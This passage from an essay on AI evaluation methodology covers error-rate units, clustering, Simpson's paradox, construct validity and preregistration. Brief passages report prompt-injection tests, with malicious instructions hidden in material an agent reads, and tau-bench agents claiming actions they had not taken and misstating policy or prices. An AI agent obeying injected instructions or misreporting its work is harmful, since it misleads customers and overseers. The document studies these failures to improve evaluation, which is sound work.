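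When a model declines to answer some questions, its error rate can also depend on whether all questions are counted or only those it answered. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and without web access, GPT-5 Thinking mini was wrong on 26% of the questions and the full GPT-5 Thinking on 40%. But mini was right on only 22% and the full model on 55%, so mini apparently gave no answer to about half the questions. Of the questions each model did answer, mini got 54% wrong and the full model 42%.

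### Later models and longer answers

OpenAI has since reported smaller gains per answer than per claim. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. The gap was wider for GPT-5.5. Its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, according to OpenAI findings quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT 5.5*. OpenAI attributed this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

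The GPT-5.5 figure is ambiguous. If 80% of the older model's claims were correct, "23% more likely to be correct" would mean that 98% of GPT-5.5's claims are correct, whereas 23% fewer false claims would mean 85%. The second reading fits how OpenAI described GPT-5.4, and the following illustration uses it. Suppose the older model made 10 claims per answer and 10% of its claims were wrong, so that 65% of its answers contained an error.

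| Invented successor | Claims per answer | Wrong claims | Answers with an error | Fall in flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% fewer false claims, same length | 10 | 6.7% | 50% | 23% |
| 23% fewer false claims, same length | 10 | 7.7% | 55% | 15% |
| 23% fewer false claims, longer answers | 12.5 | 7.7% | 63% | 3% |

In the first two rows, the gain shrinks even though the answers have not become longer. When most answers contain several errors, removing one usually leaves others in the answer. A smaller gain per answer therefore does not by itself show that a model has become wordier. In the third row, the answers contain a quarter more claims, which cancels most of the remaining gain.

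Both comparisons used conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. These conversations have high error rates, so the shrinkage is stronger than it would be in ordinary use. They also slightly favour newer models, as thezvi points out, because OpenAI chose them because older models had failed on them.

In August 2026 OpenAI was still measuring both rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on each of three sets of difficult prompts. For GPT-6 Astra, a month later, OpenAI reported the share of answers with any error and the share that repeated an error a user had flagged, but no rate per claim. These figures show that Astra's answers contained errors less often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but not whether its claims were more accurate or it made fewer of them. The share of answers repeating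 a flagged error is less sensitive to length, because adding other claims doesn't give an answer more chances to repeat that error.

Longer answers can also raise a model's score. HealthBench scores medical answers against lists of criteria, and a longer answer has more opportunities to meet them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 scores 64.2 and GPT-5 scores 63.1 before any correction, but GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and GPT-5's 2,904. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which reverses the ranking, with GPT-5.1 at 50.9 and GPT-5 at 57.7. OpenAI estimated the penalty by running several of its own models at different levels of verbosity. Because the penalty corrects for the average effect of length, it is too large for an answer whose extra paragraphs contain something the patient needed.

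### Messages, conversations and repeated attempts

The same formula applies when the units are messages in a conversation. OpenAI tests its models in long simulated conversations about mental health and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. On self-harm, it reported 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant and 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August, a statistically significant drop.

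If each conversation had ten replies and violations were independent, 29% of the older model's conversations and 65% of the newer one's would contain a violation. If instead every reply in an affected conversation were a violation, the shares would be about 3% and 10%. One bad reply may be enough to harm a person in crisis, so the share of conversations with a violation would be the more useful measure. None of these percentages would describe normal use, because OpenAI built the tests to be difficult. It saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users.

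An attacker who can retry also has more chances to succeed. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. The true averages per attempt are probably higher, because successes will cluster in the scenarios that are easier to attack.

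### Faults that no single part contains

So far, every fault has belonged to a small unit, such as a claim or a message, and larger units have been faulty only because they contained such units. Other faults appear only when the parts are read together. In 2018, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked raters to compare human and machine translations of news articles. When judging how well the translations preserved the meaning, raters clearly preferred the human versions only if they saw whole documents. A translation might call the same official "the minister" in one sentence and "the secretary" in another. Each sentence may be a good translation on its own, but someone reading the whole article may think they are two people.

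Some faults in conversations between models show up only across several messages. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, usually with one model assigned to support a proposition and the other to oppose it. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up exchanging thanks and praise in nearly the same words every time. A rater who saw any one of those messages would find it courteous, and would have to read several in a row to notice that the debate had stopped.

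Ko and Geiping measured this repetition with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much wording two texts share in the same order. The score between consecutive turns rose to 0.67–0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only to about 0.2 for Grok and Claude.

### Early turns and late turns

Averaging over a whole conversation can hide a change of ranking within it. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, gave each message weights across eight kinds of argumentative move, adding up to 1. One kind of move, concession, means yielding to the other side's position or incorporating it.

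| Average weight on concession | Turns 1–3 | Turns 18–20 | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.189 | 0.044 | 0.106 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.115 | 0.126 | 0.130 |

GPT-4o mini appears more willing to concede than Claude Haiku in the first three turns, but the order reverses in the last three, by a ratio of almost three to one. The overall average is higher for Claude Haiku and doesn't show this reversal. Ko and Geiping publish no margins of error for these weights, so the small rise for Claude Haiku may be noise, though GPT-4o mini's fall is much larger.

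GPT-4o mini's score for agreeing with the previous message, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 over the same turns, so it did not become more stubborn. Small talk, meaning social or transitional remarks with no argument in them, grew from 1.5% to 50.6% of its moves. By the end it had little left to concede, because it was already agreeing with and thanking its partner.

Since the weights must add up to 1, more small talk lowers the combined weight of everything else. Claude Haiku also made more small talk, and the weight of its comments on the conversation itself rose from 0.065 to 0.476. If an evaluator excludes both categories, concession's share of the remaining moves falls from about 19% to 9% for GPT-4o mini and rises from about 13% to 50% for Claude Haiku. The ranking still reverses, but Claude Haiku's rate of concession, which had looked stable, now appears to have roughly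 quadrupled.

These debates all had a fixed length, but in ordinary use people stop when they like. If one model's users leave after three turns and another's stay for twenty, the first model's pooled average would come mostly from early messages. Comparing the two averages would mix differences in the models' behaviour with differences in conversation length. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing the models at the same turn numbers, although the users who remain at turn 20 may not be typical of those who started.

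### Tasks that end correctly

For an agent, the largest unit is usually the task, and many benchmarks score only how it ends. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task that ends correctly although the agent violated a requirement along the way. Its count starts from tasks that a benchmark has already marked as successful, unlike the counts of forbidden tool calls discussed earlier.

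They used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. The agent has tools and a written policy, and another model, GPT-4.1, plays the customer. Three agents attempted each task four times. GPT-5 then read the full transcripts as a judge and applied six yes-or-no checks:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
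- whether it had done what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported data such as prices and dates correctly
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions.

A task passes the stricter count only if it ended correctly and passed all six.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: tasks ending correctly | 79% | 61% | 68% |
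| Shop: also passing all six checks | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline: tasks ending correctly | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline: also passing all six checks | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting. In the retail setting, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on outcomes alone but lower once the checks are applied. In the airline setting, the checks don't change the order of the three models.

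Many of the violations that made successes "corrupt" were false statements, although the word suggests an agent that broke rules to get its result. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and sorted the violations. Actions against policy made up 35% of violations for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi and 24% for Mistral. Misstatements of policy or data made up 35%, 65% and 55% respectively. If an agent changes a booking using only allowed tool calls but tells the customer the wrong refund rule, it has harmed the customer through content.

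It is unclear whether Kimi would still beat Mistral in the shop if an operator cares only about forbidden actions. Kimi's actions followed the policy in 73% of runs and Mistral's in 50%, but these rates include failed tasks. The share of runs that both succeeded and followed the policy could be 34–61% for Kimi and 18–50% for Mistral, by the same arithmetic that limits the overlap of refusals and forbidden calls.

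The stricter count is itself a measure of whether a task contains at least one error. A model that passed each of six independent checks 95% of the time would fail at least one of them in 26% of its tasks, and adding a seventh check could only lower its score. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally disqualifying, so a fabricated confirmation number counts the same as an unanswered minor question.

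Their manual reading confirmed 94–95% of the cases that the judge had flagged in the airline tasks, so false alarms explain little of the gap. The reading is weaker evidence about violations that the judge missed. Such misses could affect the comparison, because GPT-5 judged its own transcripts along with the others' and may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

Some of the original successes were also flukes. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action, but τ-bench could still mark the task as a success.

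The four attempts at each task are an example of clustering. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its shop attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded all four times on 0.79⁴ ≈ 39% of the tasks and failed all four times on 0.2%. Instead, it succeeded every time on 58% and failed every time on 8%, because some tasks were reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. When it also had to pass the six checks, it succeeded all four times on only 24% of the shop tasks. Kimi did so on 4% and Mistral on 3%.

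### When every group disagrees with the total

One model can be better than another in every group of cases and still be worse when the groups are combined. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In this invented example, two models answer the same easy questions and the same hard ones:

| | Wrong claims, easy questions | Wrong claims, hard questions | Wrong claims, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
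| Model A | 2 of 100 (2%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 82 of 500 (16.4%) |
| Model B | 16 of 400 (4%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 41 of 500 (8.2%) |

Model A is more accurate than Model B on both easy and hard questions, but its error rate across all claims is twice as high. Model A answers easy questions briefly and hard ones at length, so most of its claims are about hard questions. Model B does the reverse.

Giving both models the same questions rules this out when the question is the unit, because each model then has the same number of easy and hard cases. It doesn't when the claim is the unit, because the number of cases from each question then depends on how many claims the model makes. To compare accuracy at equal difficulty, the evaluator can calculate an error rate for each group and then average the rates using the same weights for both models. With equal weights, model A has an error rate of 11%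 and model B 14.5%. The pooled figures are still correct for estimating what proportion of the claims that reach users are false.

All six percentages in the table are true, and the paradox arises without any faulty inference. This distinguishes it from the ecological fallacy, which is a mistaken inference from groups to individuals.

The order of averaging can also change a result. Ko and Geiping used embeddings to measure how much closer two models' final messages were when the models debated each other than when each debated a copy of itself. They found that the messages were 23.6% closer when they calculated this for each topic and then averaged the results, but 44.0% closer when they first averaged each model's positions over all topics.

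A made-up example, with positions on a single line, shows how that can happen. When two models each debate a copy of themselves on two topics, the first model ends at 0 and the second at 4 on both topics. When they debate each other, they end at 1 and 3 on the first topic, and at 3 and 1 on the second. The distance between them has halved on both topics, from 4 to 2. But each model's average position is now 2, so someone who averages across topics before measuring the distance will find none and conclude that the models have converged completely.

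The order of averaging changed which model seemed to pull its partner further in 7 of the 17 pairings. Ko and Geiping base their main conclusions on the topic-by-topic figures, which is the right choice for a claim about what happens in a debate.

### How much 6,000 acts are worth

Clustering also affects how certain a result is. As with consecutive turns in the White Room, acts from one conversation hold less information than the same number from separate conversations. The usual correction is the design effect:

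design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of acts in each conversation, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike two acts from the same conversation tend to be. It is 0 if they are no more alike than acts from different conversations, and 1 if every act in a conversation has the same label. Dividing the number of acts by the design effect gives the number of independent acts that would carry the same information.

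Suppose an evaluator has labelled 6,000 acts in 200 conversations and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.1. Each conversation has 30 acts, so the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 and the data carry as much information as about 1,540 independent acts. If two models have that much data each and about half of their acts are questions, the margin of error on the difference between their shares of questions is 1.8 percentage points when acts are treated as independent and 3.5 after correcting for the design effect. A difference of 3 points would therefore look significant only without the correction.

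Labelling more of each conversation helps surprisingly little:

| Conversations | Acts in each | Acts labelled | Design effect | Worth in independent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 6,000 | 3.9 | about 1,540 |
| 200 | 60 | 12,000 | 6.9 | about 1,740 |
| 400 | 15 | 6,000 | 2.4 | 2,500 |

With 200 conversations and a within-conversation correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can never exceed 200 / 0.1 = 2,000, however long the conversations are. It is better to spread the same labelling effort over more conversations.

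Each label needs its own estimate of the correlation. Refusals may cluster, because a user who has been refused often rephrases the request, while greetings usually occur once per conversation and hardly cluster. The study of English learners by He and colleagues had 6,957 acts but only 70 sessions, or about 99 acts per session. At a correlation of 0.1, those acts would carry about as much information as 640 independent ones. Even that figure could be too high, because the sessions came from 12 learners, and two sessions with the same learner are not independent.

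An evaluator can also avoid estimating ρ by using the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole conversations or topics at random with replacement and keeps everything inside each one together. The evaluator recalculates the result for each resample and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. Ko and Geiping resampled topics 2,000 times for each pair of models. In 4 of the 17 pairs, the resulting interval for the difference in how far each model pulled its partner included zero, so it is unclear which model pulled further.

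Taking one message from each conversation removes the clustering within conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite only the last reply in each, and labelled the results to estimate how often the model would break its rules. About 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's turns were estimated to violate OpenAI's harassment policy. This method gives every conversation equal weight, regardless of length, and represents each by its final turn. If violations are more common in the middle of long conversations, the true rate per turn will be higher than the estimate.

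## Deciding what to conclude when the levels disagree

In this invented example, a school is choosing between two AI tutors and wants one that leaves the thinking to the pupil. Tutor A asks a question in 70% of its turns and tutor B in 40%. But 60% of A's questions give the answer away ("So we divide both sides by 4 and get 7, don't we?"), compared with 10% of B's. Tutor A therefore does better on an act-level measure that counts questions, but worse on a content-level measure that checks whether they give the answer away.

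An evaluator can work through a conflict like this by asking three questions in order.

| Question | If yes, what to conclude | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Do the measures answer different claims? | Both findings stand, each for its own claim | Each result beside its claim, with no combined verdict |
| Does a measure fail a validity check? | Only what the other measure supports, or nothing yet if both fail | The failed check and the result it rules out |
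| Is either difference within error? | There is no proven reversal, though a clear result on one measure still stands | Both intervals, and how much more data would settle the matter |
| None of these | The claim covers two things that can come apart | Both results, with no overall winner until an outcome shows how to weigh them |

The order matters because collecting more data can't fix a measure of the wrong thing. In the White Room, a Z-score of 33 was strong evidence that two variables were related, but not that either of them described a conversation.

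Tutor A asks more questions, and tutor B's questions give less away. Someone who wanted to know only those two things could report them and stop. But the school has a single claim in mind, that the tutor leaves the thinking to the pupil, so the evaluator has to go on to the second question.

### Defining the concept before the instrument

A measure has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence for the claim someone wants to make. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI systems often go straight from a broad idea to a measurement instrument. They recommend a four-level framework from the social sciences, shown here for the school.

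| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people might mean | "Leaves the thinking to the pupil" |
| Systematised concept: an explicit definition | The pupil has to work out the next step before the tutor reveals it |
| Instruments: the means of measuring it | Coding rules, a labelling model, a formula for combining labels |
| Measurements: the results | The share of each tutor's turns that meet the definition |

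The definition shows a fault in both of the school's measures. The question about dividing by 4 counts as a question, but it leaves the pupil nothing to work out. On the share of questions that give nothing away, a tutor that lectured all year and asked only one question would score 100% if that question gave nothing away. Both measures also miss turns like "Try the next line yourself", which leaves the work to the pupil without asking anything. The evaluator should therefore check every turn against the definition, not just the questions.

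If researchers skip the definition, the labellers have to decide what counts. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes that relied on crowdworkers but defined a stereotype only in general terms. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation was a stereotype, and they may have reached different answers.

A definition also determines what a disagreement between measures means. Measures meant to capture the same concept should give similar results (convergent validity), and measures meant to capture different concepts should give different results (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two properties as the core of construct validity, and gives tests of mathematical reasoning as an example of scores that should converge. A disagreement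 between an act measure and a content measure is therefore a bad sign if both are meant to capture one concept, but can be reassuring if they are meant to capture two. An evaluator who hasn't written down whether the measures are meant to capture the same concept can pick the more convenient interpretation after seeing the results.

AI Ludens concludes that its two verdicts on GPT-4o-mini are both "correct at their respective levels", but its second measure may not have captured content.

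Many benchmarks lack these foundations. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence of their validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa).

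Bean and colleagues recommend first defining the concept precisely and then, if it has several components, measuring each separately. They accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate. The school would therefore give each turn two labels, one for whether it asks something and one for whether it leaves the work to the pupil, and then combine them.

Official guidance now follows the same order. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), begins with objectives, then covers running the evaluation, and ends with analysis and reporting. In *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and warn that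 automatic scoring can draw them towards whatever a machine scores easily. Act labels carry this risk, since a program can find a question mark much more reliably than it can tell whether a question gives the answer away. The Network's advice does not cover interpreting results or testing how a model tends to behave, so it would not settle the school's problem.

Nobody has a perfect measure of good tutoring to check a new measure against, and safety researchers have the same difficulty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out one standard check, agreement with an established measure, because none exists for the behaviour it covers. The evaluator can still test for specific faults, such as a labelling model that marks questions as giving the answer away just because they are long.

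### What a joint label can settle

The evaluator combines the two labels by multiplying the shares. Tutor A asks a question in 70% of its turns, and 60% of those questions give the answer away. So 42% of its turns contain a question that gives the answer away, and 28% contain one that leaves the work to the pupil. The table is based on the assumption that neither tutor leaves work to the pupil in any other way.

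| Share of turns | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, and leaves the work to the pupil | 28% | 36% |
| Asks, but gives the answer away | 42% | 4% |
| Does not ask | 30% | 60% |

The two results no longer conflict. Tutor A asks more questions because it asks so many that contain their own answers, and tutor B more often asks the kind the school wants.

The evaluator still has to check whether the 8-point difference is within the margin of error. Suppose each tutor has 50 conversations of 20 turns, and the correlation within conversations is 0.1. After allowing for clustering, the margin of error on the difference is 6.9 points, so tutor B's lead is probably between 1 and 15 points. With 25 conversations each, the margin would be 9.8 points, and the evaluator could report that tutor A asks more questions, but not which tutor leaves more work to the pupil.

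Evaluators can also use a mixed model, a type of regression that jointly estimates the difference between tutors and the variation between conversations. NIST tested this approach on results from 22 language models and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

A joint label describes what the tutors do, but it can't show how much a question that gives the answer away is worth. The school's definition values it at nothing, yet hearing a step phrased as a question might keep a pupil's attention. Let w be its value as a fraction of the value of a question that leaves the work to the pupil, and let turns without a question count for nothing. The tutors' scores are then

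A = 28 + 42w and B = 36 + 4w

The two are equal when w = 8/38 ≈ 0.21. If a question that gives the answer away helps a pupil at least a quarter as much as a real one, tutor A comes out ahead, and the simple count of questions is the better guide.

Transcripts can't reveal w, because it depends on what pupils learn. Wallach and colleagues call the relevant check predictive validity: whether a measure predicts something outside itself that ought to be related to it. The school could randomly assign pupils to three versions of tutor A that differ only in the 42% of turns where it gives the answer away. One version keeps those questions, another states the answer outright, and the third asks the pupil to work it out. A week later the pupils take a test without the tutor. (Scores during the lesson would be misleading, since tutor A supplies many of the answers.)

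| Average score on the later test (invented) | States the answer | Gives it away in a question | Leaves the work to the pupil | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possible result | 50% | 51% | 60% | 0.1 |
| Second possible result | 50% | 55% | 60% | 0.5 |

In the first case, w is (51 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 0.1, and tutor B leads by 36.4 to 32.2. The evaluator can report that tutor B more often asks questions that leave the work to the pupil, and that such questions helped pupils much more than the other kind. In the second case, tutor A leads by 49 to 38, and the school's idea of good tutoring needs revising.

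This calculation assumes that the benefits of questions add up and that a question is worth the same from either tutor. If the school only wants to choose between these two tutors, it would do better to assign half the pupils to each and compare their later scores. The three-version trial is more useful for judging future tutors from transcripts alone.

### Must an evaluator always measure both levels?

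AI Ludens draws a general rule from its report on GPT-4o-mini, which is to "Always measure both Act-level and Content-level behavior" and never diagnose a model from one alone. Jeong calls the GPT-4o-mini case a "diagnostic trap" in the M-CARE paper.

The tutors support the rule, since a school that had only counted questions would have chosen tutor A without noticing that most of its questions contained their own answers. Measuring only content can mislead in the same way. In another of Jeong's cases, an agent received 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days, interpreted 54% of them correctly and never asked its user what an instruction meant. Someone who checked only the results would have seen many mistakes but not the lack of questions, which turned out to be easy to fix. After a procedure for seeking clarification was added to its instructions, the agent had no work to redo in a ten-day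 trial. The agent reported these figures about itself, and Jeong places such reports at the lowest of his four levels of evidence, but they illustrate how an act count can suggest a remedy.

One objection to the rule is that labelling both levels takes more time. If labelling content takes as long as labelling acts, an evaluator with a fixed number of hours could label 50 conversations per tutor at both levels or 100 at one. For a measure like the one in the joint table, doubling the conversations would cut the margin of error from 6.9 points to 4.9. The second label often takes less time than the first, though, because the coder has already read the turn. The evaluator can also save time by labelling the less important level in only a random sample of conversations.

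"Always" is also too strong for claims that involve only one level, such as a promise that an agent never deletes files without permission.

M-CARE's own report format suggests a more reasonable version of the rule. The format divides findings into four layers of analysis, which differ from acts and content. Jeong accepts that many cases will lack evidence for some layers, and the format is meant to make those gaps visible. An evaluator could likewise measure whichever level the claim requires, act or content, and state plainly that the other was not measured.

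### More measures, more chances to be wrong

A more serious objection is that each extra measure gives an evaluator another chance to find a favourable result. Suppose two models really behave alike and an evaluator compares them with five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one test shows a difference is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Tests on the same transcripts are seldom independent, so the chance of at least one false positive in five tests at the 5% level could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. It is easy to run more than five, since two aspects, three grains and two ways of counting make twelve combinations. Twelve independent tests would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time.

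Running several tests raises the risk of a false positive when any one significant result would count as a finding, but not when the finding requires every test to be significant. To claim both that tutor A asks more questions and that tutor B leaves more work to the pupil, the evaluator needs each difference to be significant. If each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of wrongly making the combined claim is no more than 5%.

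Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how far results can vary with an experimenter's choices. She tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, known as anchoring. She varied the model, the instructions, the question, the size and placement of the number, and the treatment of outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions that showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Some of this spread may reflect real differences in how easily a number sways each of the nine models. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether models are prone to anchoring.

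Her remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. They name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and label everything else exploratory. This answers the objection to measuring both acts and content, because the evaluator names one level as primary in advance, bases the conclusion on it, and reports the other as secondary. The school's primary measure would be the share of turns that leave the work to the pupil. The school would still report the overall share of questions, but nobody could make that the main result just because it favoured the tutor they preferred.

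Another option is to keep all five tests and test each at the 1% level, which holds the overall risk of a false positive to at most 5%. But this makes real differences harder to detect than with a single primary measure, which can keep the usual 5% threshold.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and publish one. She is replying to some economists who doubt that it is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A dishonest researcher could still run the experiment first and register the version that worked, so Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests. This makes cheating riskier but can't prevent it.

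Evaluators often have the transcripts before they choose a measure, so they can't preregister in the usual sense. But they can use some of the conversations to choose and refine their measures, and the rest to produce the reported results. The International Network recommends a similar split for tuning prompts. Each conversation should go entirely into one part or the other, because turns from the same conversation resemble each other.

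If a language model does the labelling, the evaluator can also wait for a newer one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes fixing the labelling instructions and analysis in advance, then running them on the first suitable model released afterwards. The paper tests 11 labelling set-ups on 20 models in two tasks with known answers. One task was to find AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, which were presumed to contain none. The other was to judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the correct answer should have been the second day half the time. When a set-up produced a false finding with one model, the next model failed to reproduce it in 73.9% of cases in the first task and 72.7% in the second.

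Luck may account for part of the second figure. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if the labelling model picked the second day at least 53% of the time, a low threshold they chose to catch small shifts. They also tested other thresholds. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and most such results would disappear on a second attempt with any model. Even without allowing for luck, more than a quarter of the false findings remained after the change of model, so waiting for a newer model doesn't replace checking labels against human ones.

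If the primary measure is invalid, the evaluator should report the failure and treat the secondary result as a hypothesis for the next study. But the evaluator should not ignore serious harm just because the measure that found it was secondary. If a secondary check finds that a tutor gave a pupil dangerous medical advice, the transcript is enough to establish that it happened. Correcting for multiple tests matters only for claims about how often it happens or which tutor does it more.

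*The Measurement Revolution* (2026) recommends validating measures against criteria the researcher has specified, partly because AI now makes new measures so easy to produce. The school's definition is one such criterion. It can be used to check whether any other proposed measure of the tutors captures turns in which the pupil has to work out the next step.

### A reporting checklist

In a review of 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds much more concern about how evaluators report their work than about how they carry it out. Good reporting can't make a poor measure valid, but it allows readers to spot one. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing a completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped. For a study of acts and content, the report should give:

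- the claim, and an explicit definition of the concept it depends on
- the aspect, grain and unit of analysis of each measure
- the primary measure, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing any results
- every other measure tried, including those that showed nothing
- the label definitions, the agreement between coders on each label, and the version and instructions of any judge model
- the validity checks, including any that a measure failed
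- the counts behind each percentage, with a joint table if the study labelled both acts and content
- margins of error that allow for clustering within conversations
- any level that the evaluator did not measure, and why
- the evidence linking the measure to a real harm or benefit, or a statement that there is none yet.
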